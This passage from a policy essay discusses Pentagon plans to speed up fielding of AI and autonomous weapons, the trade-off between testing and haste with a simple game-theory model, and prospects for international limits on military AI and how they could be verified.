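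- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services to set up careers in robotics;
- by 31 December, consult Congress about the command's proposed powers;
- by 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander;
- by 1 October 2027, have the command ready for initial operations.

None of these deadlines requires a test result. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't legislate. The National Law Review explains that the president can create the command under existing law, but the commander would need Senate confirmation and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

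The Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. One commander could then be responsible both for fielding systems quickly and for judging whether they work. An outside licensing body would avoid this conflict of interest.

West and Strasiser promise to test. In a letter of 19 October, quoted by MeriTalk, they wrote that "Evidence will decide outcomes" and that it would come from competitions, exercises and combat. They gave no start date for operational testing.

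Testing in combat is a sensible way to choose between cheap drones, because a unit that loses one learns something. But combat is a bad first test for a model that proposes targets, because its errors would harm civilians and the army might never learn that a target was wrong. A successful trial can also miss rare failures. After 100 strikes without a known mistake, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

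### When haste slows an army down

The Pentagon's earlier attempt to speed up autonomous weapons, the Replicator programme, began in 2023 and aimed to deliver thousands of systems by August 2025. It fell short, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed in Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025). Officials had chosen some systems that were unfinished or still concepts. In exercises, software frequently failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles, and one boat went out of control when its rudder malfunctioned. A Pentagon analysis found that many of the systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and communications, which is likely in a war in the Pacific.

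Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, thought the programme had done some very good things and wasn't that bad overall. Exercises are also supposed to reveal faults before a war starts. But the programme picked unfinished systems and did not get thousands of working ones to troops on time.

With general models, haste could also increase the distrust that Kane and Chaudhry describe. They support removing old bureaucratic barriers but argue that rushed testing makes operators more likely to bypass a model. The Pentagon would then have met its deadline with a tool that operators don't use. The argument is plausible, though they give no figures on how often this happens.

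Kane and Chaudhry also report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its seven priority AI projects and made no statements about the projects' status. The second claim needs qualifying, because in June the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced the launch of one of the seven, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and present options to commanders within seconds. However, launching the system does not demonstrate that it works.

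Safety reviews are not the only cause of delay. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon fast-tracked its replacement of Claude on classified networks, which still took about five months. Testers could have worked alongside the engineers during that time.

More testers would also make reviews faster, but the Pentagon has been cutting them. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation tests major weapons in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. The two-thirds budget cut that Liang reported would be in addition to these cuts.

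The workload could easily outgrow such an office. Suppose four suppliers each release a model every quarter and the armed forces use each model in ten licensed jobs. Testing every model for every job would take 160 rounds a year. At 3,000 cases a round and half an hour a case, the work would occupy 120 full-time testers.

The separate Responsible AI Division, which helps teach the department's AI principles, is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that period, four parts of the department had problems that more collaboration could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council,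 Staffing* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that the staff shortage and the council's uncertain role could slow the fielding of AI.

KJZZ reports that in the same GAO review, six of ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations. That may be a good sign, because teams usually have to look for risks to find them.

The public record is not enough to determine whether haste or delay does more harm. The Pentagon is not known to publish the Barrier Removal Board's waivers, so outsiders cannot check whether systems that received them fail more often. Nobody has published a count of soldiers who avoid a model they distrust, or of people who died because a useful model arrived late. Some failures may be secret, and others may look like ordinary mistakes in war.

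### A race between two states

A simple model shows how the length of a review affects the temptation to skip it. Two rival states have the same new AI system. Each can connect it to its weapons at once, or test it for *T* months and then connect it. The payoffs are invented:

- A state that connects first gains 0.25 points for each month of its lead.
- A state that falls behind loses 0.5 points a month, on the assumption that being vulnerable hurts more than being ahead helps.
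- Each untested system has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that costs both states 100 points, so it costs each of them 5 points on average.
- A tested system causes no accidents.

If testing takes two years, a state that skips it gains 0.25 × 24 = 6 points from its lead and loses 5 to the risk of an accident, for a net gain of 1 point. The table gives one state's average payoff in each case.

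| Time needed for testing | Both test | It connects at once, rival tests | It tests, rival connects at once | Both connect at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0 | +1 | −17 | −10 |
| 12 months | 0 | −2 | −11 | −10 |
| 1 month | 0 | −4.75 | −5.5 | −10 |

With a 24-month review, each state does better by connecting at once, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip the tests and lose 10 points, although neither would have lost any if both had tested.

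If a review takes 12 months, a state does best to do whatever its rival does about testing. Both can keep testing as long as each expects the other to, but a false rumour that one had skipped its tests could lead both to stop. If the review takes one month, a state does better to test even if its rival doesn't.

In general, let *a* be the monthly gain from leading, *b* the monthly loss from trailing and *c* the average cost of an accident from one untested system. Then

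restraint is stable if each state trusts the other to test: *aT* < *c*

restraint is stable even without that trust: *bT* < *c*

With these payoffs, the review has to take less than 20 months if the states trust each other and less than 10 if they don't. A licence that takes weeks is well within both limits, but one that takes years exceeds them.

Other assumptions can undo this result. If leaders think the chance of an accident is 1 percent instead of 5, the limits fall to four months and two months. If a war made each month's lead ten times as valuable, the limits would fall to two months and one month, so a one-month review would barely be worth finishing if a rival had skipped its own. A quick review that removes only half the risk of an accident also halves both limits, because a state has less reason to wait for it.

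The model also assumes that a lead ends when the other side catches up. If a month's lead could win a war, even a fast licence might not restrain anyone. The model includes only harm to the two states, so leaders who ignored deaths in other countries would take more risks than the table suggests.

### Which shortcuts would suit a general model?

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for systems that detect, jam or shoot down drones. The memo is meant to cut the time it takes to get tested systems onto military networks from months to days or weeks.

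ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a process that gives each approval step an owner, a deadline and a route for appeal. If an official hasn't answered after 30 days, the requester tells Hegseth's office rather than treating the silence as approval. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take about ten days once lawyers have the information they need. According to the department's announcement in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memo leaves the rules for using the weapons unchanged and doesn't authorise anyone to compromise safety.

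For general models, approving a class of uses in advance could save the most time if the authority approved the tests instead of the models. Before a new model for ranking vehicles came out, the authority could settle the area, the target types, the acceptable failure rate and the test cases. If a licence took 26 weeks and 20 of them went on this preparation, doing it early would cut the wait to six weeks. The authority could approve a whole class of models for an isolated chatbot that only returns text. Approving all frontier models as a class to rank targets would be unsafe, because different models fail in different ways.

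The counter-drone memo also tells the services to share results. They may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A joint task force, JIATF-401, will keep a common store of technical data and hazard assessments, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

Relying on another service's review makes sense for a jammer, which is the same device on every base. But a general model becomes a different system when a unit gives it other data, tools or instructions. The services could share tests of what a particular version can do, such as whether it can break into networks, but each would still have to test that version for its own job. Sharing reviews also means that a fault the first reviewer missed would reach every service that relied on the review.

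Under the memo, officials should grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. An authority could use the 3/*n* rule to adapt this to general models. A model that had passed 300 tests without a failure and ranked 10 targets a day would give reviewers at most three wrong targets in 30 days, on average. So would a model that had passed 3,000 tests without a failure and ranked 100 targets a day. The authority could therefore grant a 30-day approval after 300 tests instead of 3,000, if the software limited the model to 10 targets a day instead of 100.

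This trade works only where the damage from one error is limited. Interim approval would be unsafe for judging nuclear warnings, because the first failure could be catastrophic. It would also be unsafe if units could keep renewing it, because a unit that got a new model every quarter could move from one interim approval to the next and never complete full testing. The authority should require full testing of one version before it gives the next an interim approval.

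The memo's way of recording risk would be the most dangerous part to copy. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401. A denial also needs a signed explanation. Published accounts of the memo mention no matching duty to explain an approval or record the harm it causes, which makes approval the easier choice for an official who is unsure.

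The corrected version, dated 5 November, also removed a deputy general counsel's role in coordinating reviews before fielding. Completed legal reviews now reach the department's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser, and the task force's job includes removing delays. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. A licensing authority for general models should require signed reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and send them to someone with no deadline to meet.

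## Could rival states agree on such limits and check them?

States are more willing to restrain their armed forces when they expect their rivals to do the same. Governments have discussed mutual limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade and on military AI more broadly since 2023. They have agreed on some principles but not on a binding treaty.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, but they created no way to check it. Their statement did not mention software that judges whether an attack is under way. The United States, Britain and France had made a wider promise in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said that humans would stay in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. There is no clear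 record of a similar public promise from Russia.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Three of those four had already promised human control, so those three may have objected less to the principle than to other countries setting the terms.

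Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

Any inspection of AI in nuclear forces would have to start almost from nothing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. A ban on automated launch avoids that objection because it would not restrict the number of warheads.

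### A two-tier rule for autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support in these talks for a two-tier rule. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use without breaking the laws of war. The second would place limits and requirements on all others.

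The proposal resembles a combination of prohibitions and licences. Its first tier, a ban on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, adds little by itself because using such weapons is already illegal. It would do more if it named types of weapon, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does in calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Neither tier would cover targeting software like Maven.

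States disagree about definitions too. China, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the few that insist on the word "lethal", while most others fear that it would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy equipment. India, Japan and Singapore would count a weapon as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets. Most states think that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and worry that adding "identifies" would exclude some weapons. The phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" has broad support, but the United States denies that existing law requires such control.

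The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they don't bind anyone. In December 2025 the Assembly called for work towards future negotiations on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States were among the six against, and China abstained. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. In October 2026, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument in another resolution.

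The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. At its Review Conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections also led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones in its war with Russia, was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

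Early on 21 November, after negotiating all night, the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts had agreed on elements of an instrument before the conference but had not decided its legal status. They can now start drafting, but the main dispute, over whether the instrument should be binding, remains unresolved.

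Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as other states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be stricter because opponents would have no veto, but they wouldn't have to join. The United States, Russia and China never joined either earlier treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, have recently left the mine treaty.

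### Wider talks on military AI

A separate General Assembly resolution in December 2025 covered military AI more generally, including software that advises people. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the same four nuclear-armed states voted against it. It scheduled three days of informal exchanges for June 2026. Governments seem less prepared for this subject than for autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues note that only 31 states sent the UN their views on military AI in 2025, while 73 commented on autonomous weapons the year before.

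The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action. The United States endorsed the second summit's blueprint in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its outcome. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. These texts are voluntary, and a state that won't endorse voluntary principles is unlikely to admit inspectors.

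American and Chinese leaders have made more progress with each other, though mostly in agreeing to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said it would include exchanges on testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting exchanges on "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

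In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). A day later, Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of what they would contain or when the countries would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). There is no clear public evidence that the dialogue had held a formal session by early December.

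### Why software is hard to inspect

Suppose inspectors visit a drone base, examine the code in one drone and confirm that the drone cannot fire without an operator's signal. They record the code's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. After they leave, the base's staff can install a different version within minutes. If the staff restore the old version before the next visit, the hash will match the recorded one and will not reveal the change.

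Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that outsiders may be able to see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them. A drone that obeys an operator could start choosing its own targets hours later, with the same camera, radio and warhead and no visible change. A general model is even harder to classify, because a short instruction can change its job from summarising reports to ranking targets.

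Technical answers exist, but none is complete. Devices could monitor the software continuously and alert inspectors to any change. Lamberth and Scharre warn that this could backfire if an army updated its software just before a conflict and its rival took the alert as evidence of a breach. Manufacturers could instead build the permitted code into chips that nobody can rewrite. That would suit a simple barrier, such as a circuit that requires an operator's signal, but not a general model that its supplier replaces every few months.

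### What each check would find and reveal

**Inspecting physical interfaces** would be the most direct way to verify a ban on automated launch. Inspectors would trace the connections in a launch centre to confirm that no computer could send a launch order without people turning keys or entering codes. They could find an automatic link at that site, but not one at another site or one added later. They also couldn't tell whether the people with the keys were relying on an AI's warning.

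Inspectors would learn how orders reach the missiles, knowledge that would be valuable to a saboteur. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design. A state could similarly cover most of a launch centre and show only the point where a person must act, but its rival would have to trust that nothing under the covers bypassed that point. Leaders who think they are ahead also dislike openness. Trump said of AI in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

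**Records of human authorisation** could cover conventional strikes. When an officer approved a strike, software would store the time, the officer's digital signature and the target. Each day the army would send its rival a hash of the records, which would reveal nothing about the strikes but would let the rival detect any later change to the records. After the war, inspectors could open a random sample. A sample of 60 records would give them a 95 percent chance of finding a violation if 5 percent of strikes lacked authorisation, but only a 45 percent chance if 1 percent did. An army could leave a strike out of the records, but the state it attacked would know where the missile landed and could ask for the record of that strike.

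An officer's signature would not show that the officer had looked at the evidence, or even that the officer was the one who signed. Recording how long each review took would help, but a determined cheat could fake those times too. The records would also expose how an army chooses its targets and how many people review them, so states might open the records only to a neutral body, years later.

**Limits on observable hardware** avoid the problem of checking software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states that feared swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they ran. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads. Satellites, spies and battlefield wreckage could reveal violations without exposing many secrets. But armies would also lose drones under full human control, which Ukraine and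 Russia are very unlikely to give up. The method would also not detect a general model in a headquarters, since such a model can run on a few ordinary-looking servers.

States could also set rules for how autonomous machines behave, such as how close an armed robotic boat may come to another country's ships. Rivals could observe breaches without inspecting the software. But an update could change the behavior of a boat that had previously kept its distance.

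**Exchanging test procedures** would detect very little cheating, because a state could describe excellent tests and never run them. The exchange could still help an honest government find gaps in its own methods, such as never testing a model under a deadline. States could share the number and type of tests but withhold the results and test images, because these would show an enemy which decoys work.

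Through an **incident hotline**, a government would learn only what the other side chose to report, but a report could stop it mistaking an accident for an attack. Technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country is a likely trigger for a report. Each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents, then agree with the other on how serious an incident must be to share. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident involving nuclear command. Officials would have a reason to delay a warning, since it might reveal a weakness in their own side's systems.

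A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but contact remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026. An AI channel would be much more useful if both sides agreed to keep it open during political disputes.

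### Why some agreements held

Lamberth and Scharre argue that the success of an arms-control agreement depends on how much states want it and how easily they can make it work. States want it more if the weapon has little military value or seems especially cruel or destabilising. It is easier to make work if the rule is clear, states can avoid breaking it by accident, few countries have to join, and each can check the others. Whether the agreement is legally binding seems to matter less than the fear that a rival will respond to a violation in kind.

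In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the ban has held without an inspection system. The rule depends on a weapon's purpose rather than its power, so it did not go out of date as lasers improved. When the ban was adopted, armies did not yet rely on such weapons and had other ways to disable soldiers.

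Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities, partly because each feared retaliation. This restraint broke down after German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Germany then began the Blitz. Germany had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, whose governments could not retaliate in the same way, which supports the view that the restraint came more from fear than from principle.

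Verification doesn't explain the difference between these cases. The restraint on bombing collapsed even though anyone could see that bombs had fallen on London, while the laser ban survived without inspections. The ability to check therefore matters less when states have little to gain by cheating, and it cannot save a rule that they badly want to break.

| Condition | Ban on AI launching nuclear weapons | Licensed battlefield uses |
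|---|---|---|
| Military value of what states give up | Low for most, since leaders want to keep the decision | High, since faster targeting can win battles |
| Fear of the result | Very high: an error could destroy both sides | Mixed: some states expect AI to make fewer mistakes than people |
| Clarity of the rule | High: a person must order any launch | Low: limits vary by area, time, target and model |
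| Risk of breaking it by accident | Low | High: a drone may leave its permitted area |
| States needed | Nine, above all the United States, Russia and China | Dozens |
| Ability to check | Very poor without inspections | Poor for software, better for wreckage and visible behaviour |

The ban on automated launch meets most of the conditions and, like the laser ban, gives states little reason to cheat. A wider nuclear ban would be harder to agree on because military leaders see value in AI that speeds up warning, and because "AI may not be the only judge of an attack" is a less precise rule than "AI may not launch". Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably couldn't observe AI's role in nuclear command at all.

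Limits on licensed battlefield uses would resemble the old rules on submarines. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany initially tried to comply, but this left its submarines vulnerable to even lightly armed merchant ships. An army limited by treaty to 100 targets a day would face similar pressure to break the limit if its enemy were attacking 1,000.

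Complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, so a treaty should not copy the detailed conditions of a licence. Rival states could agree to ban a few types of weapon, such as weapons that attack people and cannot be recalled, and promise to test the rest. Each state would set its own licence conditions. The promise to test would be nearly impossible to check, but keeping it would rarely put an army at a disadvantage in battle, because the testing happens before the fighting.

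### Limits that nobody can check

Sceptics object that only honest states will keep to a limit nobody can verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. Limits may also constrain democracies more than other states. Lamberth and Scharre write that domestic institutions make democracies more likely to keep to a treaty after an opponent has broken it. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare" after studying violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991.

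The objection that rivals would cheat is strong when the banned system would give the cheating state a large advantage. If one army used AI to attack ten times as many targets while its rival kept to a daily limit, the army that complied could lose the war. But some limits mainly protect the state that adopts them. An automated launch system could start a nuclear war by mistake, and the retaliation would destroy the country that built the system. That country would be safer without it even if its rival secretly had one.

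The history of biological weapons supports this reply too. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, partly because his advisers saw little military value in them. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so Soviet cheating did not force it to restart its programme. Morrow's finding concerns conduct during wars, and a peacetime decision not to build a weapon is easier to keep.

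Testing is also partly in a state's own interest. In the earlier example of two rival states, each was better off finishing a one-month test even if the other skipped it. A state can adopt limits of this kind before negotiating with its rival.

Unilateral limits can also reassure a rival, but only if the rival knows about them and has reason to believe them. A statement by a president is weak evidence because a successor can drop it. A law is stronger evidence because repealing it would be public, although a government could still break it in secret. If Congress passed the proposed ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons, China and Russia would have more reason to believe American promises of human control. Inviting foreign officers to watch an exercise in which people must confirm a simulated warning would add some evidence, though the exercise might not match a real crisis.

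The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, its partly automated retaliation system, so it could not deter countries that didn't know about it. Perimeter may have been meant mainly to reassure Soviet leaders that they didn't need to launch early. The secrecy also kept foreign governments from taking the system's risks into account or asking for safeguards.

However, disclosing battlefield limits can help an enemy. If an army announces that its drones stop after 20 minutes or never enter a certain area, the enemy can wait them out or move into that area. A state could publish its bans and its licensing requirement but keep the specific limits in each licence secret. A rival would then know what the state had promised not to do, but not how to exploit the limits on a particular weapon.
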